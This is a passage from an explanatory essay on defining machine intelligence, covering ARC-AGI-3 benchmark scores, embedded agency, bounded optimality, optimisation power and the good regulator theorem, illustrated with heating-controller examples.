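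ARC-AGI-3, the third edition, places systems in interactive environments where they have to act over many turns. Humans can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the best frontier model scored 0.50% when the test was released in March 2026. GPT-6 Astra's scores in September depended on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. According to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which the foundation uses to compare models from different companies. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which let it use OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context.

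The two September scores show how much depends on where we draw the boundary of the system. They don't show a model improving over time, since the foundation published both on the same day. In Chollet's terms, the harness is part of the system before training, so any knowledge in it that helps with the tasks counts towards P. A harness that provides a general ability such as managing memory is very different from one that contains answers, but the formula would still have to treat Astra with each harness as a separate system, with its own priors and score.

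In six months, frontier performance on the test rose from 0.50% to 62.7%, from almost complete failure to success at most of what the test measures. If Astra's developers didn't have the test environments, a lookup table of memorised solutions can't explain this rise. The scores alone aren't enough to identify the cause. Astra may learn more from each turn than earlier models did, or its training may have included more material that resembles the test, or both. On Chollet's definition, the first would be a gain in intelligence, while the second would raise P and lower GD, as in the third row of the table. To separate the two, researchers would need to know what was in the training data and how much of it was relevant. Knowing only the amount of data wouldn't be enough, because Chollet's definition doesn't penalise irrelevant knowledge.

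Comparing costs doesn't solve this problem either. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the tests, finds that systems with similar accuracy can differ in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand. It cites this as support for Chollet's view, but the figure is based on performance relative to cost, and a cheap system may have had far more relevant training than an expensive one.

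The range of tasks is another limitation. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of artificial general intelligence, warns that a benchmark built around one class of abstract puzzles may measure aptitude for those puzzles instead of general intelligence. Chollet's definition allows for any range of tasks, so the warning applies to broad conclusions drawn from ARC-AGI scores, not to the definition.

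The tests also measure learning only within a single episode. *Continual-ARC* argues that for a system that works for days or weeks, it matters more whether it still has a skill when a similar job comes up, and whether that skill helps with related jobs it has never seen. A system could solve every ARC-AGI-3 environment and retain nothing from any of them.

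## Agents that are part of their environment

Most of the definitions so far describe an agent and its environment as two separate systems that exchange observations and actions. But a real thermostat is part of the room it heats. Cold may drain its battery faster, and anyone who walks in can open the case and swap the wires. An agent is embedded when its environment runs its computations, limits it and can modify it. Several researchers have tried to define intelligence for such agents, or to drop the idea of a separate agent altogether.

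### What the agent-environment loop assumes

In the loop, the environment can affect the agent only by sending it observations, so nothing in the world can damage its memory or rewrite its program. The environment also waits for each action, so the agent can calculate for any length of time, and the calculation has no side effects. None of this is true of a physical machine. A controller that plans the heating gives off heat while it calculates, which slightly changes the temperature it is predicting.

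Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, use two characters to illustrate the difference between an agent outside its environment and one inside it. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only on the screen and affects it only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself because he isn't in the game. Emmy is inside the world she is trying to change. She is made of the same materials as everything else, so the world can alter her and she can alter herself. The world may also contain copies of her.

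Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei "dualistic". Their main example is AIXI, the agent with the highest universal intelligence. AIXI considers only computable environments but isn't computable itself, so it couldn't exist in any of the worlds it reasons about. Demski and Garrabrant object that embedded agents have to solve problems AIXI never faces, such as how to reason about themselves, and that a closer approximation to AIXI wouldn't solve these problems. They don't object to AIXI being impractical, since a theory can be useful even if nobody could run it.

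### Bounded optimality

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian (1995) drop the loop's assumption that computation takes no time or resources. They argue that no system can meet the traditional ideal of perfect rationality, which has opened a wide gap between theory and practice. They propose bounded optimality instead. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program for the same machine would do better in the same environments.

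Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, restate this as a formula:

$$\pi^*=\underset{\pi\in\Pi^M}{\arg\max}\;\sum_{q\in Q}p(q)\,u(h(\pi,q))$$

M is the machine, and Π^M is the set of policies that some program can carry out on it. Q is a set of environments, and p(q) is the probability of environment q. The history h(π, q) is what happens when policy π runs in environment q, and the function u scores that history. The bounded-optimal policy π* is the one in Π^M with the highest average score over Q. On each turn, the machine runs the program for a fixed time, such as a hundredth of a second. If the program hasn't chosen an action by then, the machine takes a default action, and the program continues calculating on the next turn.

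Suppose a controller decides once a minute whether to heat a room, and its score is the share of the time that the room is comfortable. A simple rule takes 1,000 steps of calculation per decision and keeps the room comfortable 80 per cent of the time. A planner takes a million steps and would manage 99 per cent if its decisions arrived on time. The planner is better on a chip that performs a million steps a minute. But if the chip performs only 10,000 steps a minute, the simple rule is better, because the planner needs 100 minutes for each decision. While it calculates, the heater stays off by default, and the room is comfortable only 10 per cent of the time.

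The definition also avoids a regress. An agent with limited time could try to work out how long to think about a decision, but that takes time too, and so does deciding how long to spend on it. Bounded optimality compares whole programs by their results, with all their thinking time included, so a program needs to reason about its own reasoning only if doing so improves its results. The memory limit also rules out the huge lookup table, which no real machine could store.

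A bounded-optimal agent may not be very intelligent. The thermostat's rule may well be the best possible program for a chip with a few bytes of memory. A large computer may run a program far from the best it could run and still control many more kinds of room. To compare them, we would have to look at their scores, not at how close each one comes to the best program for its machine. The machine now has limits, but it is still outside the environment, so nothing in the environment can damage it.

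### Orseau and Ring: the environment runs the agent

Orseau and Ring remove the remaining separation between agent and environment in stages. They begin with a program that can modify itself within limits on its computing time and memory. On each turn, it reads the latest observation and outputs an action and the program that will run on the next turn. The new program might differ from the old one only in containing the observation, so "program" here includes everything the agent remembers.

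In the next stage, called space embedding, the program only proposes its successor. The environment receives the proposal and returns the version that will actually run. This may be the proposed version, or one that an engineer has updated or a fault has damaged. The agent no longer needs a separate channel for observations, because the environment can write information directly into its memory. Such an agent could in principle predict that people will give it new sensors or more efficient code. AIXI can't make such predictions, because its own program is not part of any environment it considers.

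An environment that contains the agent's code can also reward agents differently based on their code. Orseau and Ring point out that for any agent, some environment always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. So no agent can do as well as every other agent in the long run in all environments. An agent can end up in this "hell" because of its program, whatever it does, whereas in Leike and Hutter's proofs it ended up there for choosing the wrong action.

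So far, a separate and infinitely powerful device still runs the program. The final stage, space-time embedding, gives this job to the environment. The designer no longer has to set a time limit, because the environment determines how much computing the agent gets. The agent's choices are simply part of what happens in the world, and the distinction between actions and observations disappears. All that remains is a series of states π₁, π₂, π₃ and so on, which begins with the initial program. Its value is

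$$V(\pi_{<t})=\sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\,\bigl[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\bigr]$$

Here π_{<t} stands for the states before time t, and π_{1:t} for the states up to and including time t. ρ is the probability that the environment produces the state π_t next. The utility function u scores the states so far, and γ_t is the weight of time t. The formula adds the weighted utility at time t to the value of everything that follows, and averages over the possible next states. V is the expected total weighted utility if we start the world with a given program.

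One problem remains. Nobody knows anything about the environment before the program starts, and the best initial program might be infinitely long. Orseau and Ring therefore limit its length to l̃ bits, which they interpret as the number of bits that programmers are prepared to write:

$$\pi^*=\underset{\pi_1:\;\ell(\pi_1)\le\tilde l}{\arg\max}\;V(\pi_1)$$

The limit applies only to the initial program. Afterwards, the agent can grow as far as the environment allows.

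A calculation shows what embedding changes. Suppose a programmer can install one of two programs in the heated room. The fast program runs the heater at full power and keeps the room at exactly 20 degrees, for a utility of 1 per hour. But full power also heats the controller. After each hour there is a 10 per cent chance that the heat permanently corrupts its memory, and from then on the utility is 0. The gentle program uses half power, which never does any damage, but the room is sometimes a little cold, so it earns 0.9 per hour. If ten hours count equally, the fast program's value is

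$$V=\frac{1+0.9+0.9^2+\cdots+0.9^9}{10}\approx 0.65$$

and the gentle program's is 0.9. In the ordinary loop, where nothing can damage the controller, the fast program would win by 1 to 0.9. It would also win with embedding if only the first three hours counted, though narrowly, by 0.903 to 0.9.

Orseau and Ring's example is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules about their neighbours. The initial program is a small square of cells, and one pattern inside it is the agent's "heart". The utility is 1 as long as the heart survives and 0 afterwards, and this goal need not be written anywhere in the square. Small moving patterns called gliders may arrive from outside and destroy the heart, so the best initial square is the one whose heart has the longest expected survival. If the square is large enough, the best one may have to learn about its surroundings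 and react to them in sophisticated ways.

### How the earlier measures fit in

Orseau and Ring describe their measure as merging Legg's and Russell's measures and going beyond them. They don't prove that either is a special case, but we can get close to both by choosing a suitable ρ. Suppose ρ describes a world containing a sealed computer that exchanges only actions and observations with its surroundings. The computer runs the initial program and never alters it except to record observations. If the computer performs a fixed number of steps per turn and u is the score for some task, the best program is the bounded-optimal one for that computer, among those that fit the length limit.

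To get universal intelligence, we assume that the world outside the seal does not change until the program has chosen its action. We make this world a mixture of all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones, and define u to return the reward. This ranks agents as Legg and Hutter's measure does, but only agents that are finite programs, which excludes AIXI.

When an agent is part of its environment, its score depends on more than its policy. Suppose two programs would choose the same action after every history, but one needs ten times as much calculation and overheats its chip. They are equally intelligent according to Legg and Hutter, but the second has a lower score in an embedded world. Its internal processing affects the score only through physical effects, such as heat, delay and the space it takes up, so the example does not support the view that intelligence depends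 on the processing itself. If the lookup table fitted within the limit and its physical effects were no more harmful than those of a learner with the same policy, the two would have the same score.

### Who supplies the prior and the utility function

The formula doesn't specify ρ, u or γ. Orseau and Ring admit that we especially lack insight into ρ, because it represents the universe we live in. They suggest using a universal mixture like AIXI's, adjusted for what we know about the world. This brings back the problem of choosing a reference machine, at least for the aspects of the world we don't know.

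The choice of u matters even more. If u rewards only an open door, a program that does nothing may be as good as any other in a room where a doorstop already holds the door open. In *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, Leuenberger (2017) takes each state to be the state of a whole brain and sets u to the amount of pleasure in it minus the amount of suffering. For ρ he uses a universal prior, updated on the brain's present state. This may be useful for his questions, which are about copying and exploiting minds, but with this u, a contented brain that does nothing could have a higher V than a brilliant and unhappy one. V can measure intelligence only if u rewards results that are difficult to achieve, or if we average over many different goals.

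It's also unclear what the agent is. Once the world starts running, the boundary between the program and everything else may blur or disappear. Orseau and Ring say that π_t may then be only a window onto whichever part of the environment the utility function examines, which could be all of it. They list "Who is the agent?" among the questions their framework lets people discuss, but they don't answer it.

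According to Orseau and Ring, only the processes that set the initial program, such as programmers, make a genuine choice. Programmers are part of the environment too, but the formula describes someone who surveys all possible programs from outside and picks the best. Demski and Garrabrant object that this amounts to a superintelligent designer, and that embedded agents can't step outside the universe to think about how to think. This is a good objection if we want to know how an embedded agent should reason, because the formula implies only that the best program will deal with questions about itself as well as its environment requires. It has less force against a definition of intelligence, because a definition can rank agents by a standard that none of them could calculate.

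### A world model that has to include the agent

An agent that is bigger than its environment can store an exact model of it and work out the consequences of every action. If it doesn't know which environment it is in, it can store a model of each possible one and discard those that conflict with its observations. AIXI works roughly like this. Demski and Garrabrant argue that an embedded agent can't do this, because it is smaller than its world and the world it has to model includes the agent.

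An agent that is part of its environment is too small to represent that environment in full detail. For example, a controller with 8 bits of memory can be in 256 states. The controller and a single wall switch together can be in 512, so the controller has too few states to represent every combination. If it modelled itself in full detail, it would use all its memory and have none left for the switch. A real room contains an enormous number of air molecules, which a controller has to describe with a single number, the temperature.

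An agent that is part of its environment cannot hold a complete, detailed model of it, but it can still know some things about the whole world. A program can contain a description of its own code, using a standard trick called quining. Demski and Garrabrant also accept that a small agent might know the true laws of physics and the exact initial state of the universe, but it could calculate only some of the consequences, and only approximately. They call uncertainty about such consequences logical uncertainty. Standard probability theory does not account for it because the theory assumes that a reasoner knows everything that follows from its beliefs.

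An agent whose hypotheses are all simplifications also loses some mathematical guarantees. Most results about AIXI's success assume that the true environment is one of its hypotheses. Without this assumption, an agent that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule will still predict almost as well as its best hypothesis, but its beliefs may swing back and forth forever, and its estimates of things it can't observe may be badly wrong.

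Including the agent in its own model creates a further difficulty, even with unlimited memory, because the agent's beliefs about the world affect its actions, which in turn affect the world. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to mapping a road that is still being built, when the builders will see the map and build the road somewhere else, so no map can be right. Two players of rock-paper-scissors are in a similar position if each tries to predict the other.

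A definition of intelligence therefore can't require an embedded agent to have a complete model of its environment, since no such agent has one. Whether the agent needs a partial model, and of what, is a separate question.

### Predicting one's own actions

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) include the agent in its own model. The agent's hypotheses describe universes rather than environments. A universe here is a rule that gives the probability of the agent's next action as well as its next observation and reward. The agent starts with a weight for each universe. After each observation and each of its own actions, it raises the weights of the universes that predicted that event well. It uses the weighted universes to predict what it will do next (its self-model) and what it will observe if it takes a given action (its environment model).

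Hutter and others had already studied a version of AIXI that predicts its own actions. But that agent keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the environment, so it learns nothing about the world from its own choice of actions. Meulemans and colleagues instead treat an agent's actions as evidence about the world, especially about other agents that work the same way.

Suppose two copies of a program play a game for money. Each gets $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets $5 and the other gets nothing. One copy assigns equal probability to two possible universes. In one, each copy cooperates with probability 0.99, and in the other, each defects with probability 0.99.

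If this copy cooperates, the probability of the cooperative universe rises from 0.5 to 0.99. The other copy will then cooperate with probability 0.98, so the expected payoff is $2.94. If this copy defects, the other will cooperate with probability 0.02 and the expected payoff is $1.08, so the agent cooperates.

Many decision theorists would call this a mistake. In causal decision theory, an action's value depends only on what it causes, and one copy's choice doesn't cause the other's. The probability that the other copy cooperates therefore stays at 0.5 either way, so defecting is worth $3 and cooperating $1.50. Meulemans and colleagues use evidential decision theory instead, partly because it makes such cooperation possible. They add that it suits today's AI models, which estimate how likely one thing is given another and can't easily represent an intervention from outside.

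If an agent that predicts its own actions is certain that it won't take one of them, the probability of any result given that action is undefined, because it is zero divided by zero. Demski and Garrabrant use a choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill to show how this can disable an agent. If the agent knows that it will take the $10, it can't calculate what taking the $5 would be worth. Meulemans and colleagues therefore require the agent to give every possible history some probability, however small. Including one universe in which everything is random is enough to meet this requirement.

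A harder requirement to meet is that the agent's hypotheses include the actual universe. If the agent gives that hypothesis some weight at the start, its predictions will converge to the truth, even in a world that keeps changing because other agents are learning. But the actual universe contains the agent, so the agent's hypotheses must include its own behaviour. AIXI doesn't meet this requirement because it considers only computable environments and is not itself computable. Adding AIXI to the hypotheses doesn't help, because the larger set changes the agent's predictions and so its behaviour, and the new behaviour may be missing from the set. Two agents that model each other can repeat this process forever.

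Meulemans and colleagues break the loop with a reflective universal inductor, a prediction method that works even in universes whose inhabitants use the same method. They prove that one exists. They also show that agents meeting the requirement end up responding almost as well as possible to their own beliefs about themselves and others.

This answers part of Demski and Garrabrant's challenge because the world model now includes the agent, but the agent still isn't smaller than its world. Nobody could build the ideal agent, since it starts with every computable universe among its hypotheses and the world still has to pause until it acts. When this agent looks for the best plan, it replaces its self-model with the plan and so assumes that it will carry the plan out. The risk that heat might corrupt its memory would therefore give it no reason to choose the gentle heating program over the fast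 one. Orseau and Ring's definition covers that possibility but doesn't explain how an agent could reason about it.

### Optimisation power in bits

Some researchers begin with physical outcomes instead of a program. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky asks how small a target a process has hit. We need a ranking of the possible outcomes from best to worst and a way of counting them. If N outcomes are possible and N₊ of them are at least as good as the one that occurred, the optimisation power is

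$$\log_2\frac{N}{N_+}\ \text{bits}$$

A process that reaches the best of 1,024 equally likely outcomes has a power of 10 bits. If it reaches the fourth best, its power is 8 bits, because four outcomes are at least that good.

Measuring a mind's optimization power requires knowing how it ranks outcomes, and we could invent a ranking to fit whatever happened. If we toss a coin thirty times and then suppose that a mind wanted exactly the sequence that came up, we credit that mind with 30 bits of power. Yudkowsky answers that we should posit a goal only if doing so shortens our description of events, including future ones. If a coin always lands heads, adding that it wants to doesn't shorten the description. Orseau and colleagues later based their test for distinguishing agents from devices on a similar comparison.

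How outcomes are counted matters just as much. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), which reviews several proposals, assumes a default distribution, which gives the probabilities of the outcomes if the agent doesn't act or takes some standard action. Suppose a ball in a valley could be in any of 1,024 positions, and it rolls to the lowest. The valley has 10 bits of optimisation power if all positions are equally likely by default, but zero if the default is what gravity would do anyway, because the ball was then certain to reach the lowest position.

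We can apply the same measure to the heated room. Suppose that without a controller, each whole temperature from 0 to 31 degrees is equally likely, and that outcomes are better the closer they are to 20. A thermostat that keeps the room at 20 degrees has 5 bits of power. A planner that does the same also has 5 bits, even if it could do much more elsewhere. After someone swaps the wires, the thermostat lets the room cool to the outside temperature, say 5 degrees. Since 27 of the 32 temperatures are at least as close to 20, its power falls to about a quarter of a bit. A planner that notices the problem and corrects its facts still has 5 bits.

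With the first way of counting, the ball has twice as many bits of power as the thermostat or the planner. Yudkowsky wouldn't conclude that the ball is more intelligent, because he defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which requires success on many kinds of problem without wasting resources.

Commenters on *Measuring Optimization Power* raised several cases that show why counting bits isn't enough to measure intelligence. If we give a fool the password to an enormous abandoned bank account, he can achieve far more than Einstein, but he hasn't become more intelligent. A machine whose goal is to prevent a coin from landing heads can achieve at most about one bit, even if it vaporises the coin and searches the universe to make sure.

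Another reader compared two tasks with an output of ten million bits. In the first, no two neighbouring bits may differ. Only two outputs qualify, all zeros and all ones, so success is worth 9,999,999 bits, but a few lines of code can do it. In the second, the output must be a sound file of a pleasant song. Far more outputs qualify, so success is worth fewer bits, although the task seems much harder. Yudkowsky replied that the first task seems easy to us only because we see the short program at once, and that it would be the harder one for a searcher that could only try random outputs. The reply is correct, but it means that the bits measure how small the target is, not how difficult it is for a particular agent to find.

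### Optimising systems

Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, defines an optimising system as a physical system that tends to move towards a small set of target states from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, even if something disturbs it on the way. He counts a ball in a valley as a simple example, because it rolls to the bottom wherever we put it, even if we push it on the way. A satellite doesn't qualify, because after a push it stays in its new orbit.

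Flint considers the whole system and doesn't ask which part does the optimising. We can sometimes identify that part, as when a robot moves a vase. For a growing tree we can't, and he compares the question to asking whether a planet or its star does the orbiting. His definition suits embedded agents well because we can apply it without first drawing a boundary around the agent.

He compares systems in two ways. The first is robustness, which is how many kinds of disturbance a system can recover from and how large they can be. The second is whether a tiny change can give the system a new target. The table below applies both tests to the ball, the thermostat and a planner that can correct its facts.

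| Change | Ball in a valley | Room with thermostat | Room with planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A push, or a window open for ten minutes | Returns to the bottom | Returns to 20 degrees | Returns to 20 degrees |
| A barrier on the slope, or swapped wires | Stops at the barrier | Drifts away | Returns after the planner corrects its facts |
| A tiny change of target | Not possible | New setting on the dial | New goal in memory |
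| One wrong bit in the program | No program to damage | No program, if mechanical | May fail completely |

The doorstop isn't an optimising system by this definition. It keeps the door open, but if someone kicks it away, it doesn't come back. Flint treats a bottle cap the same way, because it keeps water molecules in the bottle but doesn't bring back any that are outside.

As the last row shows, a more sophisticated system isn't more robust in every respect. Flint imagines a robot that makes sure the ball reaches the bottom of the valley. It can lift the ball over a barrier, which gravity can't, but one changed sign in its code could make it carry the ball to the top. He still calls the valley with the robot more robust. Flint avoids having to choose a boundary, but to justify such comparisons in general, we would still have to decide how much each kind of disturbance counts, much as Legg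 and Hutter had to choose weights for environments. We would also need a way to measure sets of states before we could call the target smaller than the basin.

### Is optimisation intelligence?

There is a good case that intelligence and optimisation are closely connected. McCarthy's formula is about achieving goals in the world, and an optimising system reliably produces a particular result in the world. Flint describes a continuous range of increasingly robust systems, from the ball alone to the ball with a clever robot. If we extend this range to systems that reach many different targets despite unforeseen obstacles, it becomes hard to say what they lack that an intelligent system has. The optimisation approach also works for agents inside the world, while universal intelligence requires an agent outside it.

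But the ball doesn't seem to have even a little intelligence. It gets to the bottom because of the shape of the valley, and McCarthy put the word "computational" in his formula to exclude advantages of this kind. Trees are a harder case, because, as Flint points out, a tree can grow a new trunk after someone cuts it down, and no machine recovers so well from such damage. If robustness were intelligence, we might have to rank trees above chess programs.

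Optimisation may not be necessary for intelligence either. Flint gives a network that recognises faces in pictures as an example of an AI system that isn't an optimising system. One of Yudkowsky's readers imagined a vastly intelligent program with all kinds of sensors but no way to affect the outside world. It changes nothing, so it has no optimisation power. We could still call it a powerful optimiser because of what it would do with a robot arm or internet access, but we would then be judging it by what it could do in other circumstances, not by what it has done.

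Yudkowsky's fuller definition is more convincing than either extreme because it adds range and efficiency to optimisation. The ball and the thermostat each have one narrow domain, so neither scores well. A planner does better if it can use facts about many kinds of situation, and a learner can succeed in worlds its designer never described to it. But both additions bring back earlier problems. We have to decide which domains count and how much, as with universal intelligence, and specify the resources used to measure efficiency, as with bounded optimality.

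Optimisation is a narrower concept than intelligence, but *Defining optimization* says that an exact definition of it has also been hard to find, even though people tend to feel they know it when they see it. The paper seeks one because it considers powerful AI systems dangerous mainly for their ability to optimise their environment strongly. Whether we also call the systems intelligent makes little difference to that danger.

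## The good regulator theorem and what it proves about models

The good regulator theorem, a result from 1970, is correct but proves much less than its name suggests. People who think that success requires a model often cite it as mathematical proof. An agent does seem to need some way of predicting what each action will lead to if it is to choose well between several. The planner in the heated room, for example, compares predicted temperatures before it switches the heater. But the thermostat also keeps the room at 20 degrees, and it stores no predictions.

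### What counts as a model

Part of the difficulty is the word "model". Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, finds the meaning of "world model" "surprisingly ambiguous". Researchers use the term for systems that predict how an environment will change, for video generators, for learned simulators, and for systems that predict observations and actions together. Even a policy can be regarded as implicitly containing a world model. Zhu defines the term broadly, as any learned representation that captures aspects of an environment's structure, state or dynamics and supports understanding, prediction or decisions.

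In the heated room, a controller might store the present temperature, the rate at which the heater warms the room, or a rule for when to switch the heater on. Predicting the temperature ten minutes from now requires both the present temperature and the warming rate. The switching rule alone isn't enough, so it isn't a world model in the predictive sense used here, though one could loosely call all three models because they relate to the room.

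The engineer Roger Conant and the cybernetician Ross Ashby, who proved the theorem, were aware of the problem. Their paper, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970), begins with a tabletop replica of Chartres cathedral, which is obviously a model. Other models are less exact. A relief model of Switzerland may exaggerate the heights, and a subway map may be right only about which stations connect. Conant and Ashby found no natural boundary between models and everything else, and they admitted that one could make practically any claim about models true by adjusting the definition.

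### Conant and Ashby's claim

In 1970, Conant and Ashby claimed to show that there is no better way to control a system than by modelling it. People were already building models of air traffic around New York and of the hormone balances of pregnant sheep, in the hope that the models would help control these systems. According to the paper's abstract, any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic with the system it regulates, which normally means having the same structure. Conant and Ashby applied this to the brain, which regulates the body's chances of survival, and wrote that there could no longer be any question "whether the brain models its environment: it must".

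Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, writes that the claim underpins theories of the brain as a predictive organ, but adds that the theorem has a proof only for limited settings. Crutchfield, in *Requisite Complexity*, reinterprets the original paper using modern information theory, for a collection of foundational papers on complexity.

The proof uses three variables. S is the state of the system, R is what the regulator does, and Z is the outcome, which S and R together determine. In one of Conant and Ashby's examples, a hunter shoots at a passing pheasant. S covers the movements of the bird and the gun, R is what happens in the hunter's brain, and Z includes whether the shot hits. In the heated room, S could be the weather, R the heater's power, and Z the indoor temperature.

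The system's state varies at random, with fixed probabilities. A regulator is a rule that gives the probability of each action R for each state S. To find the best rule, we need a measure of success. Conant and Ashby consider whether the outcome falls within a set of good ones, and how large the error is on average, but choose entropy. It also works for outcomes that we can classify but not measure, such as the species of fish in a trawl.

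### Entropy and the proof

Entropy measures how unpredictable something is:

$$H(Z)=-\sum_z p(z)\log_2 p(z)$$

Here p(z) is the probability of outcome z, and the result is in bits. If one outcome is certain, the entropy is 0. Two equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 1 bit, and four have 2 bits. If one of two outcomes has a probability of 0.9, the entropy is about 0.47 bits, because we can usually guess the outcome. For Conant and Ashby, regulation succeeds when H(Z) is as low as possible.

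In the discussion below Harwood's *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025), Harwood describes low entropy, which makes an outcome predictable, as often necessary for reaching a goal but not sufficient. Nobody would want to live in a room that averaged 25 degrees but varied between −25 and 75. A reader objected that a bad thermostat could keep a room at 40 degrees just as precisely as a good one keeps it at the right temperature.

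Conant and Ashby prove in two steps that the simplest optimal regulator follows a fixed rule that assigns one action to each state of the system. If R is the regulator's action and S is the system's state, then R = h(S) for some function h.

Suppose a regulator sometimes responds to the same state in two different ways, which lead to different outcomes, z₁ and z₂. Let z₁ be at least as likely as z₂ overall. We can change the regulator so that it always produces z₁ in this state. This moves probability from z₂ to z₁, which lowers the entropy because z₁ was already at least as likely. The original regulator therefore wasn't optimal, so an optimal regulator always gets the same outcome from the same state.

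The regulator might still choose at random between actions that lead to the same outcome. Conant and Ashby regard this as unnecessary complexity. If we pick one of these actions for each state, the outcomes stay the same and the regulator follows a fixed rule.

Harwood illustrates the proof with three equally likely states and three actions. The table gives the outcome of each combination.

| | State s₁ | State s₂ | State s₃ |
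|---|---|---|---|
| Action r₁ | z₁ | z₂ | z₃ |
| Action r₂ | z₃ | z₁ | z₂ |
| Action r₃ | z₂ | z₁ | z₁ |

One regulator responds to s₂ with r₂ and to s₃ with r₃, both of which produce z₁. In state s₁, however, it tosses a coin to choose between r₁, which produces z₁, and r₂, which produces z₃. Overall, z₁ has a probability of 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 5/6, and z₃ has a probability of 1/6. The entropy is

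$$\tfrac{5}{6}\log_2\tfrac{6}{5}+\tfrac{1}{6}\log_2 6\approx 0.65\ \text{bits}$$

Since z₁ is the more likely outcome, we can improve the regulator by having it always respond to s₁ with r₁. Every state then leads to z₁, and the entropy falls to zero. A regulator that tossed a coin between r₂ and r₃ in state s₂ would do equally well, because both actions lead to z₁. But the coin toss is unnecessary, so this regulator isn't one of the simplest.

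Conant and Ashby point out that, because of this result, a designer searching for the best regulator need only consider fixed rules. With three states and three actions, there are 27 fixed rules but infinitely many rules that involve chance.

### Why a fixed rule need not be a model

Conant and Ashby call the regulator a model because a function h maps each state of the system to an action of the regulator, so we can work out the action from the state. The reverse isn't always possible, because h may give the same action for many states, or for all of them.

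A doorstop shows how little a regulator has to do to count as a model under the theorem. Let S be the wind, R what the doorstop does and Z the position of the door. The doorstop does the same thing in every wind and the door stays open, so the entropy of Z is zero, and no regulator could be simpler. The doorstop therefore satisfies the theorem and is a model of the wind by Conant and Ashby's definition, even though nobody could learn anything about the wind by examining it.

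The function can also be trivial in the opposite way. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, notes that a regulator would count as a model if it passed on the system's state unchanged. He thinks the original paper may have the most misleading title and summary he has seen on a piece of mathematics. One of his complaints is that the proof assumes that the regulator has perfect information about S. A regulator given the system's exact state has nothing to reconstruct, so its action can depend on S without any modelling.

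Conant and Ashby claim less in their comments on the theorem than in their title. They concede that some optimal regulators aren't models, but add that all of these are unnecessarily complex. The concession covers only regulators that act at random for no reason, so it doesn't apply to the doorstop.

The theorem also leaves open how a regulator produces its actions. If a planner and a lookup table respond to every state in the same way, both satisfy the theorem or neither does. Harwood calls such results behavioural, not structural. They limit which actions can go with which inputs but allow any internal structure that produces those actions. Someone who thinks intelligence depends on mechanism therefore can't use the theorem to show that a successful agent has a particular mechanism.

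Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, argues that the theorem provides no evidence that agents need internal models, because its definition of a model is so permissive that it applies even to systems that don't use one. He thinks a real model must make predictions that represent variables in the system, and that the agent must be able to use these predictions to guide its behaviour. The doorstop makes no predictions, so it fails this test.

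Conant and Ashby stated their definition of "model" openly, and the theorem is true under it. But their conclusion about the brain is interesting only if "model" means something closer to what Thobani means by it, and they have not proved the conclusion in that sense.

### Whether the theorem covers thermostats

The reader who raised the problem of the room at 40 degrees had a more basic objection. A real thermostat measures the outcome it controls, which is the room's temperature. In the theorem, the regulator responds to S and does not observe the outcome, Z. The theorem also leaves out time and any effect of the outcome on the system. The reader concluded that thermostats, and all of control theory, fall outside the theorem, and that a thermostat regulates a room without modelling anything.

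Harwood accepted that the setting is a toy model and doubted he could give a practical example that would answer every objection. He was interested in what the theorem could contribute to a theory of agents, not in building better thermostats. But he suggested that S could be the initial state of a system and Z its final state, with the same process repeating at each step.

On this reading, S is the room's temperature now, R is the thermostat's signal and Z is the temperature a minute later. A thermostat then fits the theorem's setup for a single minute, and its signal is a function of the present temperature. But the designer gave it that rule, so we learn nothing new from the theorem. Over longer periods, the heater also affects the next temperature that the thermostat measures, whereas the proof requires the probabilities of S to be independent of the regulator. Conant and Ashby allow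 these probabilities to change slowly with time, but this doesn't cover changes that the regulator causes.

Conant and Ashby call such devices error-controlled regulators, and they believed the theorem applied to them. In their example, a centre in a cow's brain makes the muscles and liver generate more heat, but only after the blood has cooled. This is normally a reserve, because nerves in the cow's skin detect cold air and the body produces more heat before the blood cools. Conant and Ashby consider error control primitive because it can never remove all the variation in the outcome, whereas a regulator that responds to the cause of a disturbance can, at least in principle.

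The more advanced method compares less favourably when the causes are hard to observe. A controller that relies on an outdoor thermometer may keep the room at exactly 20 degrees as long as only the weather changes, but it will not respond if twenty guests warm the room. The thermostat never regulates perfectly, but it responds to the guests, the weather and an open oven in the same way, using only their effect on the room's temperature.

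### The internal model principle

The internal model principle, which Francis and Wonham published in 1976, is a separate result from control theory. In its usual form, it states that a feedback regulator must contain a dynamic model of its environment. Harwood explains Wonham's more abstract version in *The Internal Model Principle*. In this version, a controller and its environment change together in steps, according to a fixed rule, and there are three main assumptions. First, once the pair is in a certain set of good states, it stays there. Second, anyone who watched only the controller from then on could work out which state the pair started in. Third, the controller receives an error signal only when something is wrong, so while the pair is in a good state, the controller's next state depends only on its present state. It follows that each good state of the pair has its own controller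 state, and that the controller's states change in step with the environment.

For example, suppose the temperature outside follows the same cycle every day, and a controller keeps a room at exactly 20 degrees. The controller never has an error to respond to, but it still has to supply more heat at night than in the afternoon. It therefore needs something inside it that follows the same cycle, such as a clock with a heating schedule.

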